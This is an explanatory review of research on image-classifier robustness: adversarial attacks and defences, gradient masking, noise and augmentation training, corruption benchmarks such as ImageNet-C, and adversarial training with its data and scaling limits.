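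Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, trained the defence with its published code and tested it again. Under AutoAttack, their copy's accuracy was 61.8% on CIFAR-10 and 47.9% on CIFAR-100, in line with the claims. Attacks adapted to the defence's randomness and voting rule reduced accuracy to 10.9% and 13.6%, respectively.

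A classifier that gives every picture the same label scores 10% on ten equally common classes under any attack, so almost no useful accuracy remained on CIFAR-10. The same classifier would score 1% on CIFAR-100, so the 13.6% that remained there is small but real. Zhang and colleagues used 100 test pictures and could not test the best version because its inventors had not released the larger models.

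The first version of the re-evaluation reported accuracy close to zero, but its attack had a bug. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025) showed that the attack ran in rounds and measured each round's change from the previous round's result instead of from the original picture. The changes could therefore add up to 160/255 after 20 rounds. Zhang and colleagues acknowledged the bug, and the figures above come from their corrected version.

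With the limit enforced, Fort measured more than 20% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-100 for a stronger version of the classifier. He calls this figure preliminary, and he co-invented the defence, so it deserves less weight than the independent result. Even if the figure is right, it is less than half of the claimed robustness.

Fort also questions whether every successful attack should count as a failure. He showed a lecture audience two attacked pictures and a short list of classes, and people mostly chose the attacker's class, calling a house a road and a sea a mountain. This is weak evidence, since there were only two pictures and few classes to choose from. But a limit of 8/255, or about 0.03 per value, is well above the level at which people start to notice changes, and CIFAR pictures are small and vague, so some attacks within the limit may really change what the picture shows.

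### How a weak test makes a defence look strong

An attack can only show that errors exist. If it finds none, either there are none within the limit or the attack was too weak, and we can't tell which from the accuracy figure alone.

Most strong attacks follow the gradient of the classifier's loss. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) defines gradient masking as when a network's gradients are not useful for finding adversarial examples. The network still misclassifies those examples, but the attack can't use the gradients to find them. Noise in the classifier can cause this because it makes the gradient differ from one pass to the next. Zhang and colleagues plotted the loss of Fort and Lakshminarayanan's classifier around a picture and found a spiky surface, which became much smoother when they held the randomness fixed.

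Several checks can expose a weak test:

- Zhang and colleagues altered the classifier so that every picture was certain to have an adversarial example nearby, then ran the original attack on it. The attack succeeded only 60% of the time, so it was missing errors that had to exist.
- An attacker who may change every pixel by any amount should always win. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), a study of attacks on classifiers used in voting, applied this check and found one attack that still left a network with 16% accuracy.
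- Ford and colleagues suggest measuring accuracy in random noise, which needs no gradients. They tried it on several ImageNet defences that other researchers had already broken, and none had improved on an ordinary network.

The noise check would probably not have caught Fort and Lakshminarayanan's classifier, because it had trained on noise and should do well in it.

Fort and Lakshminarayanan also gave a more intuitive argument for their classifier's robustness. Attacks on it often produce changes that people can interpret, such as cat-like features when the target is "cat", and adversarially trained networks behave the same way. Zhang and colleagues reply that robust networks often have this property but a network can have it without being robust. Attacks on an earlier defence, ME-Net, also produced interpretable changes, and ME-Net turned out to have little robustness.

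### Tests since 2025

*PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) is the largest recent comparison, with 229 trained networks covering seven data sets and ten architectures. The training methods include uniform, Gaussian and Laplace noise, six forms of adversarial training, and variants of noise training that give extra weight to the noisy copies with the highest loss. The team scored each network on attacks and on random perturbations within the attack's limit, and they call the second measure probabilistic robustness.

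Noise-based methods kept more accuracy on clean pictures, and their results carried over better from training pictures to new ones, but they were less robust to attacks. Adversarial training improved robustness to both attacks and random perturbations, and in most cases it beat the noise-based methods even on random perturbations. The team concluded that adversarial training generally also makes a classifier robust to random perturbations, but that training for robustness to random perturbations does not generally make it robust to attacks.

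When the border is flat, giving extra weight to the hardest noisy copies only slightly narrows the gap between the two approaches. The worst of 20 random copies of a CIFAR-10 picture is, on average, about 1.9 sigma closer to the border than the original. An attacker using a perturbation of the same length can move the picture about 55 sigma closer.

*Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (2026) starts from adversarial training instead and gives less weight to the most extreme attacked pictures. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, networks trained this way did better under random perturbations than those trained with six other methods, but slightly worse against worst-case attacks than those trained with the unweighted form of adversarial training. Even when training begins from attacks, better results under random perturbations can therefore come with worse results against worst-case attacks.

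*Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness* (2026) compares Gaussian noise on the input with structured noise inside the network, where the random changes to different units are correlated. Training with input noise at a sigma of 0.25 and the internal noise together worked better than using either alone, most clearly against strong attacks. This is evidence that heavy input noise adds some robustness, but internal randomness can also interfere with the attack itself, so the network may look more robust than it is.

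*Studying Various Activation Functions and Non-IID Data for Machine Learning Model Robustness* (2025) proposes combining adversarial training with a little Gaussian noise in both training and testing. It adds the noise after the attack has produced its adversarial examples, to distort the calculated perturbation. Dziedzic and Krishnan's results give reason to distrust gains measured this way, because an attacker who expects the noise can adjust for it.

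### Why some tests find a benefit and others find none

Much of the disagreement comes from differences in the size of the attack relative to sigma. In the 2014 experiment, the plus-or-minus noise had a standard deviation of 0.25 per pixel, and the attack could move a digit by an L2 distance of 7. By the limit that Rajput and colleagues proved for linear classifiers, training on a few million noisy copies at that strength guarantees a margin of at most about 1.6. A network could have gained that whole margin and still failed almost every time. Ford and colleagues measured distance directly, so their results showed even a gain too small to stop a full-sized attack.

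This makes the positive and negative findings compatible. Training on heavy noise pushes the decision boundary away from the image, perhaps by a few sigma at best, which can stop attacks that move the image less than the distance gained. Most attacks at the usual limit of 8/255 move it farther. The largest reported gains came from classifiers that also added noise when classifying images, and those gains shrank when the attacker accounted for the noise.

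Nearly all the noise strengths reported in these experiments, from 0.1 to 0.4, are also far too strong to go unnoticed. By the same theorem, training on 1,000 noisy copies of each CIFAR-10 picture with a sigma of 0.01 can guarantee protection against a change of at most about a third of one brightness step per value, which is too small for an ordinary image file to store.

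## Does training on some kinds of noise protect against kinds left out?

Many classifiers never face an attacker, but they have to handle corruptions such as sensor noise, blur, fog and file compression. Training on noise helps against the kinds of noise in the training data. It would be much more useful if it also helped against corruptions the trainer never thought of.

### Better than people at one kind of noise, lost at another

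In *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018) compared how well people and neural networks name objects in damaged pictures. They sorted ImageNet photographs into 16 everyday classes, such as dog, car and chair. In a laboratory, participants saw each picture for 200 milliseconds, followed by a burst of noise, and clicked on one of the 16 classes. Twelve experiments, most with five or six participants, produced 82,880 trials.

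Three networks trained on ordinary photographs roughly matched people when only the colour of the images was changed. People did better on every other distortion, slightly at low contrast and by a larger margin under blur, rotation or noise. Under strong noise, one of the networks classified almost every image as a bottle.

The researchers then trained new networks on distorted pictures. All used the ResNet-50 design, which is common in image classification, and started from random weights. The researchers distorted each picture afresh during training, at a strength drawn from the levels used in the tests. Two of the distortions were kinds of noise. Uniform noise adds a random number to each pixel, with every value between two limits equally likely. Salt-and-pepper noise turns randomly chosen pixels completely black or white.

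| Training data | Accuracy on the trained distortions | Accuracy on noise left out |
|---|---|---|
| One distortion | Well above people's | Close to chance |
| All distortions except one kind of noise | High on all eight | 11% to 14% |

A network could learn eight distortions, including one kind of noise, and still fail on a kind left out of its training. A network trained on the left-out noise scored above 70%, where chance is 6.25% with 16 classes. A network trained only on salt-and-pepper noise performed at chance on uniform noise. The two look much alike to people, although Geirhos and colleagues compared them only informally and did not collect human data on salt-and-pepper noise.

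Networks trained on uniform noise plus one other distortion did better than the single-distortion networks, both on the distortions they had trained on and on a few they had not. But they had also trained for twice as long, and a network trained for that long on uniform noise alone improved too, so the extra distortion may have contributed little.

Salt-and-pepper noise turns some pixels black or white and leaves the rest unchanged, so a network can do well by ignoring extreme values and using the other pixels. This strategy fails against uniform noise, which alters every pixel. It is a guess that the networks learned this strategy, but it would explain why learning to handle one kind of noise did not help with the other.

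### Noise training that carried over

Two years later, Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020), in *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, reported a much better outcome. They tested on ImageNet-C, a collection introduced in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (2019). It contains the ImageNet test photographs altered by 15 corruptions, each at five strengths. The corruptions fall into four groups: noise, blur, weather and digital effects such as compression.

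They took a ResNet-50 already trained on clean ImageNet photographs and trained it further, adding Gaussian noise to half the pictures in each batch. The best sigma was about 0.5, which is half the range from black to white and about fifty times the rough limit of visibility. The table gives accuracy for most of the corruptions, averaged over the five strengths.

| Corruption | Ordinary network | After Gaussian noise training |
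|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 29% | 58% |
| Impulse noise | 24% | 57% |
| Defocus blur | 39% | 47% |
| Motion blur | 39% | 43% |
| Snow | 33% | 35% |
| Frost | 38% | 44% |
| Fog | 46% | 44% |
| Brightness | 68% | 68% |
| Contrast | 39% | 39% |
| Pixelation | 45% | 55% |
| JPEG compression | 53% | 62% |

Average accuracy over all 15 corruptions rose from 39.2% to 49.4%. Over the 12 that were not noise, it rose from 42.3% to 47.1%, so the benefit extended beyond noise. Accuracy on clean photographs hardly changed (76.1% before, 75.9% after).

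Rusak and colleagues trained a network on speckle noise, which is stronger where the picture is brighter and is not among ImageNet-C's 15 corruptions. The network's accuracy under impulse noise, ImageNet-C's version of salt-and-pepper noise, rose from 24% to 49%. Training on one kind of noise did help with another in this case.

They then replaced the Gaussian noise with pixel changes drawn at random from a learned distribution. A small second network learned which distribution caused the most classification errors, and the two networks trained in turn. This raised average accuracy to 51.1%. Without the noise corruptions, the average was 47.7%, only 0.6 points higher than with plain Gaussian noise. When they let neighbouring pixels change together, accuracy on snow rose from 36% to 39%, probably because the learned noise looked more like snow.

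Gaussian noise training also helped slightly against attacks. When an attacker could change each value by up to 0.001, about a quarter of a brightness step, accuracy rose from 18.1% to 28.1%.

### Do the two results conflict?

Rusak and colleagues point out that Geirhos and colleagues trained their networks on far stronger noise than they did. Four of the earlier study's eight levels of salt-and-pepper noise replaced at least 50% of the pixels, and the highest replaced 95%. Before adding uniform noise, Geirhos and colleagues also turned each picture grey and cut its contrast to 30%. This shrinks the differences between pixels, so a given amount of noise hides the picture as well as 3.3 times as much noise would at full contrast.

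The networks also saw different shares of clean pictures. Half of each batch was clean in the 2020 study, while in 2018 only one in eight salt-and-pepper levels was free of that noise. Rusak and colleagues began with a network that could already recognise objects, and got worse results when they tried noise training from random weights.

Ford and colleagues had also found that training with Gaussian noise helped only slightly on corrupted photographs. They too trained from random weights. They used a different network and added noise of varying strength to every picture. The training procedure therefore seems to matter as well as the strength of the noise, but nobody changed these conditions one at a time, so how much each contributes is unknown.

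The findings are compatible. The 2018 experiments showed that a network can learn to handle one kind of heavy noise without getting any better at handling another. Training a network that already works on moderate noise gives it partial protection against many other corruptions. Its accuracy on corruptions other than noise was 47.1%, still almost 29 points below its accuracy on clean photographs.

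Neither study supports the version of the proposal that uses noise people cannot see. The weakest noise whose strength Rusak and colleagues report has a sigma of 0.08, which people would easily notice.

### Frequency as a predictor

The gains in the table are uneven, partly because corruptions differ in how finely they change a picture. Any picture is a sum of wave patterns, from low-frequency ones that vary slowly across the frame to high-frequency ones that alternate from pixel to pixel. The Fourier transform computes the strength of each pattern. *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (2019) links a corruption's frequency content to how well differently trained classifiers handle it.

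Noise that changes each pixel independently is, on average, equally strong at every frequency, but the coarse patterns in photographs are much stronger than the fine ones. As sigma rises, the noise therefore hides the fine patterns first, and a classifier trained on these noisy pictures has to rely more on coarse patterns.

This fits most of the table. Noise training raised accuracy by 4 to 10 points on blur, pixelation and JPEG compression, which mainly destroy fine detail that a noise-trained classifier needs less. It gave no benefit on fog, which adds a slowly varying haze, or on low contrast, which weakens the coarse patterns along with the fine ones.

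Training on worst-case perturbations can have a more extreme effect. Rusak and colleagues found that a larger network trained this way had 4.6% accuracy on foggy images, compared with 49.1% for an ordinary network of the same depth. On low-contrast images, the figures were 9.3% and 42.8%.

The noise in the training data is only one influence on which frequencies a classifier uses. Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023), in *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models*, measure a network's sensitivity to each frequency by taking the Fourier transform of its gradient with respect to the input. They found that the frequencies networks are most sensitive to depend on the data set, the training method and the architecture. They also improved accuracy in robustness tests by adding a penalty that changes this sensitivity.

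Uniform and salt-and-pepper noise both change each pixel independently, so both spread about evenly over all frequencies. Yet training on one gave no protection from the other, so frequency alone can't predict whether training on one kind of noise will protect against another.

### Similarity as a predictor

Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, found that an augmentation helps most with corruptions that it resembles. They measured resemblance with a neural network that had trained with only standard augmentation:

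1. Apply an alteration to a set of pictures and record how it changes the activity in the network's last hidden layer.
2. Average that change over the pictures. The result, f, is a list of numbers that describes the alteration.
3. Compute f for many random alterations from the training scheme, and the average f for the corruption.
4. Take the distance from the corruption's average to the nearest of the training alterations.

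In symbols, the distance between a training scheme and a corruption is

$$d = \min_{a}\,\big\| f(a) - \mathbb{E}_c[f(c)] \big\|$$

where a runs over 100,000 sampled training alterations and c over examples of the corruption.

The formula uses the nearest training alteration because a few similar examples are enough to protect against a corruption. Mintun and colleagues trained networks on mixtures of impulse noise and motion blur, then tested them on impulse noise. Errors stayed low until impulse noise had almost disappeared from the mixture. The distance between the average training alteration and the average corruption grew steadily as the share of impulse noise fell, so it predicted the errors poorly.

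They then trained on CIFAR-10 with every possible combination of nine common alterations, 512 schemes in all. For 12 of 15 corruptions, the schemes' distances and error rates had a rank correlation above 0.6. Brightness was an exception, perhaps because their measure describes it badly.

Some training alterations resemble left-out corruptions in ways that are easy to miss. Overlaying several shifted copies of a picture produces something like motion blur. "Solarize", which inverts bright tones, scatters bright pixels much as impulse noise does. A network trained with these alterations does well on motion blur or impulse noise even though neither appears in its training data by name.

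### How overlap inflates claims about the unseen

Researchers who test augmentations usually remove any that also appear in the benchmark, which lets them describe the benchmark's corruptions as unseen. But if near-copies of those corruptions remain in the training data, good results may show little more than that the network learned the corruptions it was tested on.

To check this, Mintun and colleagues wrote 30 new corruptions and kept the ten least like those of ImageNet-C. They chose the strengths so that the new set, ImageNet-C-bar, was about as hard as the old one for a network trained with standard augmentation. They fixed the selection before looking at how the other augmentations performed. The table gives the reduction in error rate relative to that network, in percentage points.

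| Added augmentation | Gain on ImageNet-C | Gain on ImageNet-C-bar |
|---|---|---|
| AutoAugment (learned mixtures of common alterations) | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| Pictures repainted in other styles | 5.7 | 1.9 |
| Gaussian noise in square patches | 8.8 | 1.1 |
| AugMix (blends of several altered copies) | 8.9 | 5.3 |
| Learned noise of Rusak and colleagues | 9.3 | 3.8 |
| DeepAugment (pictures altered by a neural network) | 11.5 | 6.7 |
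| DeepAugment with AugMix | 17.1 | 9.4 |

Every method lost part of its gain on the new corruptions. Training on patches of Gaussian noise lost seven eighths of its gain, and training on learned noise lost more than half. Five networks whose robustness came mainly from other sources, such as more data or a different architecture, showed no consistent drop, so the new corruptions were not simply harder. The networks in the last three rows came from the methods' inventors and used different training settings, which makes their gains less comparable.

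Even the remaining gains depended on which new corruptions the benchmark included. When two of the ten were removed, AutoAugment and the noise patches had error rates of 57.3% and 57.2%, almost the same as the standard network's 57.4%. AugMix still had a small advantage, at 54.3%.

Overlap does not always inflate results by much. Efe and Temizel (2026), in *Robust Logical Anomaly Detection under Capture Shifts via Synthetic Anomalies*, trained a classifier to spot products with missing, extra or wrongly combined parts. They darkened some test pictures by up to 60% and shrank the scene in others by up to 15%. Because common augmentations make similar changes, they trained one version of the classifier with brightness and size changes and one without.

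Their score is the percentage chance that the classifier rates a random faulty product as more suspicious than a random correct one, so guessing scores 50.

| Training | Unaltered test pictures | Mixed altered and unaltered pictures |
|---|---|---|
| With overlapping augmentation | 94.9 | 94.1 |
| Without it | 93.2 | 92.5 |

The overlapping augmentations added about the same amount to both scores. The classifier's robustness therefore did not come from seeing the test alterations in advance, although the first row alone could not have shown this. Efe and Temizel base their robustness claim only on the version without overlap. That version was still trained with blur and noise, which may have helped, and the test covered only two artificial changes to images of factory products.

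### Does it help to train close to the original?

*A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness* (Yoo and Yoon, 2025) offers a general theory of when augmentation should help. A network is at a flat minimum if small changes to its weights barely increase its loss. A small change to the weights can have the same effect on the output as a small change to the picture, so a network trained to tolerate small changes to pictures should also tolerate small changes to its weights. Other researchers had already linked flat minima to better performance on new data.

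Their main condition is that the augmentation leaves no hole around the original. There must be some radius γ such that every picture within it could occur as an altered copy:

$$p(x+\delta \mid x) > 0 \quad \text{for all } \|\delta\|_2 \le \gamma$$

The least flat network with zero loss on the whole distribution of altered pictures is at least as flat as the least flat network with zero loss on the original distribution. The theorem allows the two to be equally flat, so it doesn't guarantee an improvement.

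A final theorem limits the error on new, shifted data by the sum of three terms: the error on augmented training data, half of a divergence between the original and the shifted data, and a term that shrinks as γ grows. The divergence is

$$\mathrm{Div} = 2\,\sup_A \big|P_{\text{original}}(A) - P_{\text{shifted}}(A)\big|$$

where A is any set of pictures. If a program can reliably tell corrupted pictures from clean ones, as it can with heavy noise, Div is close to 2 and half of it is close to 1. The limit then allows an error rate of about 100%. No augmentation reduces this term, so the theorem promises almost nothing about heavy corruptions.

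The theorem is also of little use for invisible noise. Uniform noise of up to one brightness step per value covers every perturbation only up to an L2 norm of 0.004, and a typical draw on a CIFAR-10 picture is about 32 times longer. Gaussian noise meets this coverage condition at every radius, but noisy copies of a dog and a cat can then coincide, so no network can reach the zero loss on all copies that the theorem requires.

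Yoo and Yoon trained networks with five augmentations and counted how many altered copies stayed close to the original. The table gives the results for CIFAR-100, along with errors on its corrupted version, CIFAR-100-C. RandAugment applies common alterations at random, PixMix blends in other images, and StyleAug uses a neural network to change a picture's style.

| Augmentation | Copies within an L2 distance of 0.5 | Errors on CIFAR-100-C |
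|---|---|---|
| None | | 59.1% |
| AugMix | 9.9% | 42.6% |
| RandAugment | 3.8% | 46.6% |
| PixMix | 0.1% | 35.1% |
| DeepAugment | 0.01% | 62.3% |
| StyleAug | under 0.01% | 70.9% |

The methods with practically no copies near the original failed to help, as the theory predicts. But Yoo and Yoon's own figures contradict their further conclusion that more nearby copies bring a larger benefit. PixMix did best, though its share of nearby copies was about one eightieth of AugMix's. On ImageNet, AugMix and DeepAugment had almost equal shares, but AugMix reduced errors on ImageNet-C by 0.03 points and DeepAugment by 12.7. The copies' variety, or their resemblance to the test corruptions, could explain these results better than their closeness to the original does.

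### Recent gains and where they carry over

*Suppress and Diversify* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) shows the same unevenness. Its method finds the parts of a network whose responses change least when a picture is corrupted, then builds varied copies of them during training. Adding this method to AugMix lowered the average error across corruptions, measured relative to AlexNet's, from 72.8 to 68.1 on ImageNet-C but raised it from 74.8 to 75.4 on ImageNet-C-bar.

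A more encouraging result in their tables comes from a ResNet-50 trained with a modern recipe, which combines stronger augmentation with other improvements to training. It scored 66.5 on ImageNet-C and 66.1 on ImageNet-C-bar (lower is better), compared with 76.7 and 79.4 for the ordinary version. The benefit was at least as large on the less familiar corruptions, although the comparison can't separate the effect of augmentation from that of the rest of the recipe.

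*Robustness Emerges Early in Training Dynamics, but Is Not Preserved* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) examines where in a network the benefit arises. AugMix and a modern training recipe both narrowed the gap between accuracy on clean and corrupted pictures in the later layers but left the first layers almost unchanged. Those first layers respond most consistently to corrupted pictures early in training and less consistently as training goes on.

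The team therefore stopped updating the first layers early in training. This raised a ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet-C from 39.2% to 42.5% without any advanced augmentation. Resetting the layers to an earlier state and using a better training recipe raised it to 46.5%. In 2020, training on Gaussian noise had raised accuracy from the same 39.2% to 49.4%, but it had an advantage because three of the 15 test corruptions are noise.

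### What a list of corruptions can show

A better average on ImageNet-C shows that one classifier handles the benchmark's 15 corruptions, at the strengths tested, better than another. Extending the claim to other corruptions requires some reason to think they resemble those 15.

If the 15 kinds of corruption were a random sample of all the kinds a classifier will meet, and the classifier handled every one, it could still fail on up to 18% of all kinds, at 95% confidence. But they are not a random sample, and many are closely related, with three kinds of noise and four of blur, so they provide less evidence than 15 independent draws would.

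Stability training, an early failure on ImageNet-C, illustrates the need for variety. It teaches a network to give a noisy picture the same output as the clean one. Its inventors tested it on pictures with subtle differences and suggested that it also helps with JPEG compression. In the tests that introduced ImageNet-C, it did not improve robustness even to unseen kinds of noise.

Mintun and colleagues recommend that developers treat corruptions like any other data in machine learning, by tuning their augmentation on one set and reporting results on a separate, dissimilar set. A score for each corruption is also more informative than an average, which can rise by ten points, as it did for Rusak and colleagues, while accuracy in fog falls.

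Artificial corruptions may also differ from what cameras record. Photos taken in low light, for instance, have sensor noise and uneven illumination as well as darker pixels. Studies disagree about whether robustness to artificial corruptions carries over to real ones. Mintun and colleagues suggest that the answer depends on how closely each study's artificial corruptions resembled the real ones.

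## What changes when training searches for the worst perturbation?

Adversarial training is also data augmentation, but the trainer searches for a permitted perturbation that the current network handles badly and trains the network on it, instead of drawing perturbations at random. Goodfellow and colleagues did this in 2014 with a single-step search. Most later work builds on the version that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues developed in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017).

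### The objective and the training loop

Mądry and colleagues write the goal as one formula:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big]$$

Here θ stands for the network's weights, L is the loss, and S is the set of permitted perturbations, called the threat model. The inner maximum is an attack on one picture, and the outer minimum is ordinary training on the attacked pictures. Noise training replaces the maximum with an average over δ.

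For CIFAR-10, with a limit of 8 brightness steps per value, training runs like this:

1. Take a batch of training pictures and move each one to a random point within the limit.
2. Work out for each pixel value whether raising or lowering it would increase the loss, and change it by 2 steps in that direction.
3. Pull back any value that has moved more than 8 steps from the original. Do steps 2 and 3 seven times.
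4. Adjust the weights to lower the loss on the altered pictures, with their original labels.
5. Take the next batch and attack the updated network.

The search in steps 2 and 3 is called projected gradient descent. The attack starts again after every update, unlike in the simple defence that Jia rejects, where a trainer attacks the finished network once and retrains it on the results.

The method depends on the search coming close to the true maximum loss. Mądry and colleagues tested this by running the search from 100,000 random starting points around each of five pictures. The runs found many different perturbations with nearly the same loss. They concluded that other attacks using gradients were unlikely to do much better, though a few isolated, much worse perturbations could exist. Later tests mostly support them. Their CIFAR-10 network classified 45.8% of pictures correctly under their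 strongest attack on it, and *Doing More with Less* (Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues, 2021) reports 44.04% for the method under the stronger AutoAttack suite. Fort and Lakshminarayanan's defence lost far more accuracy when other researchers attacked it properly.

### One chosen copy against many random ones

A linear classifier shows why the choice of perturbation matters so much. Suppose it has 3,072 weights, each +0.1 or −0.1, and gives a photograph of a dog a score of 5. It converts that score into a 99.3% probability of "dog". Each pixel value may change by up to 8/255, or about 0.031.

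The worst perturbation lowers every value with a positive weight and raises every value with a negative one. Each change takes 0.0031 off the score, and together they take off 9.6, which brings the score down to −4.6. The classifier now assigns a 99% probability that the picture is not a dog.

If the trainer instead raises or lowers each value by 0.031 at random, the score typically changes by 0.17. Even the worst of a million such copies would lower it by only about 0.85. The classifier labels all of them correctly, with almost no loss.

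The chosen copy also changes the weights far more than a random copy does. With cross-entropy loss, a training step changes the weights in proportion to the altered picture multiplied by the probability that the classifier gave to the wrong answer. For the chosen copy, that probability is 0.99, and the perturbation shrinks every weight by 0.031 times the step size. For a random copy, the probability is 0.007, and the noise pushes about as many weights up as down. On average, a random copy shrinks each weight by 0.00000065 times the step size, so it takes about 47,000 random copies to match the shrinkage from one chosen copy.

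For any linear classifier, training on the worst perturbation is the same as ordinary training with the correct answer's score reduced by

$$\varepsilon\,\|w\|_1 = \varepsilon\sum_i |w_i|$$

This penalty grows in proportion to ε, while Bishop's penalty for random noise grows with σ², which is far smaller when the changes are faint. Training also strengthens weights that help predict the label, so roughly speaking a weight stays nonzero only if its pixel value differs between the classes by more than the attacker can change it. Training on the worst perturbation would therefore remove the weights on a faint pattern of one brightness step, while noise training would hardly change them. In a neural network the slopes differ from picture to picture, so the trainer has to repeat the search for each one.

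### What it costs

The CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues trained got 87.3% of clean pictures right, compared with 95.2% for the same design after ordinary training.

Training also takes longer. With a ten-step search, each training step takes about nine times as much computation as an ordinary one, according to *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024). Searching in one step, as Goodfellow and colleagues did, is faster. But when Mądry and colleagues tried this with large perturbation limits, the networks learned to handle the narrow set of perturbations that a one-step search produces and had no robustness against a longer search.

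The network also has to be larger, because a border that must stay out of a box around every picture may need many more bends than one that only has to separate two groups of pictures. When Mądry and colleagues trained small networks against a strong attack, some gave every picture the same label, even though the same networks classified well after ordinary training.

The most serious limit is that robustness on the training pictures carries over poorly to new ones. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) trained a CIFAR-10 network that withstood attacks on practically all of its training pictures. It classified 47% of test pictures correctly under attack and about 87% without one. The search had found bad enough perturbations, but the network had learned to resist them mainly around its 50,000 training photographs.

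### Why robustness takes more pictures

Schmidt and colleagues explain this with a simple model of data. Each picture in one class is a fixed pattern θ plus Gaussian noise, and each picture in the other is −θ plus noise. The entries of θ are about 1 in magnitude, and the noise is larger, with a standard deviation proportional to $d^{1/4}$, where $d$ is the number of values in a picture. One labelled picture is enough to classify new ones with at most 1% error. The classifier multiplies the new picture by the labelled one, value by value, and sums the products. Over many values, the shared pattern adds up while the noise mostly cancels.

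To withstand an attacker who can change each value by ε, the number of pictures n has to be in the range

$$\frac{c\,\varepsilon^2\sqrt d}{\log d}\;\le\; n\;\le\; c'\,\varepsilon^2\sqrt d$$

where c and c′ are constants and ε is not too small. A classifier built from one picture has weights that are mostly that picture's noise. This does little harm on a new picture, whose own noise is unrelated. But an attacker can push every value against its weight, including the weights that contain only noise. Averaging n pictures shrinks the noise in the weights by a factor of √n, and since the noise has a variance proportional to √d, n has to grow in proportion to √d.

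√d is 55 for a CIFAR-10 picture and 388 for a 224 by 224 colour picture. The theorem does not specify the constants, so these figures show how the requirement grows but not the number of photographs needed.

The lower limit holds for every learning method that starts from n pictures. Training on noisy copies of those pictures is one such method, so in this model no number of copies can make up for having too few pictures. The attacker also doesn't need to see the classifier, because the proof uses a single perturbation for each class.

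Robustness is easier to achieve on some other kinds of data. In a second model, every value is either +1 or −1 and leans slightly toward one of them depending on the class. Linear classifiers again need many more pictures to be robust than to be accurate, but a classifier that first rounds each value to +1 or −1 needs no more, because rounding undoes any small change. MNIST digits are close to this model, and Schmidt and colleagues found that adding a rounding step gave nearly the best known robustness to changes of 0.1 per pixel. Photographs have too many intermediate values for rounding to work.

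### Ordinary augmentation, and generated pictures

Adversarial training with too few photographs also leads to robust overfitting. Late in training, accuracy under attack keeps rising on the training pictures but starts to fall on the test pictures. A common remedy is to stop training early. Three groups tried augmentation methods such as CutOut and MixUp, which give the network more varied pictures, but found that they did not beat plain cropping with early stopping.

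Gowal and colleagues give a likely reason, which is that the altered copies stayed close to pictures the network already had. They made 10,000 altered pictures with each method and found each one's nearest neighbour using LPIPS, a learned distance. The nearest neighbour was a training picture for 96% of the MixUp pictures and 94% of the CutOut pictures, and a test picture for well under 1%. For real photographs from another collection, the nearest neighbour was a training picture about as often as a test picture (30% and 29%). Copies with faint noise would presumably stay even closer to the training pictures.

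Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues (2021), in *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness*, made ordinary augmentation useful by combining it with weight averaging. They kept a running average of the network's weights during training and used the averaged network at the end. Averaging helps most when successive versions of the network are all good, but robust overfitting makes the later ones worse. CutMix prevented this overfitting, and together with averaging it raised accuracy under attack from a previous best of 57.14% to 60.07%, at the usual perturbation limit of 8/255.

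Generated pictures helped more. The team used a diffusion model, a network that makes pictures by gradually removing noise from random static, and trained it only on the CIFAR-10 training set. Adding a million of its pictures raised accuracy under attack to 63.58%. Rebuffi and colleagues combined these pictures with CutMix and got 64.20%.

A much cruder generator also helped slightly. Gowal and colleagues fitted a 3,072-dimensional bell curve to the 5,000 training pictures of each class and drew a million random pictures from the ten curves, all extremely blurry. They trained a smaller network on batches with four original pictures for every random one, and its accuracy under attack rose from 54.44% to 55.37%. Ten repeated runs of the baseline had a standard deviation of 0.39 points. Random pictures can therefore help when they are new pictures of a class, but noise training adds random changes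 to existing pictures.

This is compatible with the theorem of Schmidt and colleagues, even though the generators had seen only the same 50,000 photographs. The theorem limits what the best possible method can learn from n pictures, and earlier training methods probably fell well short of that limit. A generator's design also includes assumptions about how pictures vary that the classifier's own training lacks.

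### The best results and a possible ceiling

Bartoldson and colleagues used the same approach on a much larger scale. They trained networks of eight sizes on up to 100 million generated pictures each and fitted formulas for how the loss falls as the network, the data and the quality of the generated pictures improve. They found that earlier record holders had used networks too large for the amount of data. A network with 79 million adjustable weights, trained on more pictures with the same amount of computation, beat one with 267 million. Their best network trained on 500 million samples and reached 73.71% accuracy under AutoAttack.

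| Training (CIFAR-10, limit 8/255) | Clean pictures | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.8% | 0% |
| Adversarial training, 2017 | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| Best with the original pictures only, 2020 | 85.3% | 57.1% |
| A million generated pictures added, 2021 | 86.9% | 63.6% |
| Larger scale, 2024 | 93.7% | 73.7% |

The 2017 figure comes from a weaker attack than the later figures do. Most of the loss in clean accuracy had disappeared by 2024, at least on these small images.

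The 2024 record may have been broken since. For *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) picked 18 networks from RobustBench, a public ranking of robust classifiers. They included the method of Bartoldson and colleagues but no network from 2025 or 2026. They describe neural networks as still far less robust than human vision.

From their formulas, Bartoldson and colleagues predict that larger networks and more data would raise accuracy under attack to about 90% at most. Reaching 90% would take roughly 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end processors. Their record network took a little over 10²¹ operations. The forecast extrapolates across nearly nine powers of ten, so the 90% ceiling could easily be wrong, but it suggests that scale alone is a slow way to improve accuracy under attack.

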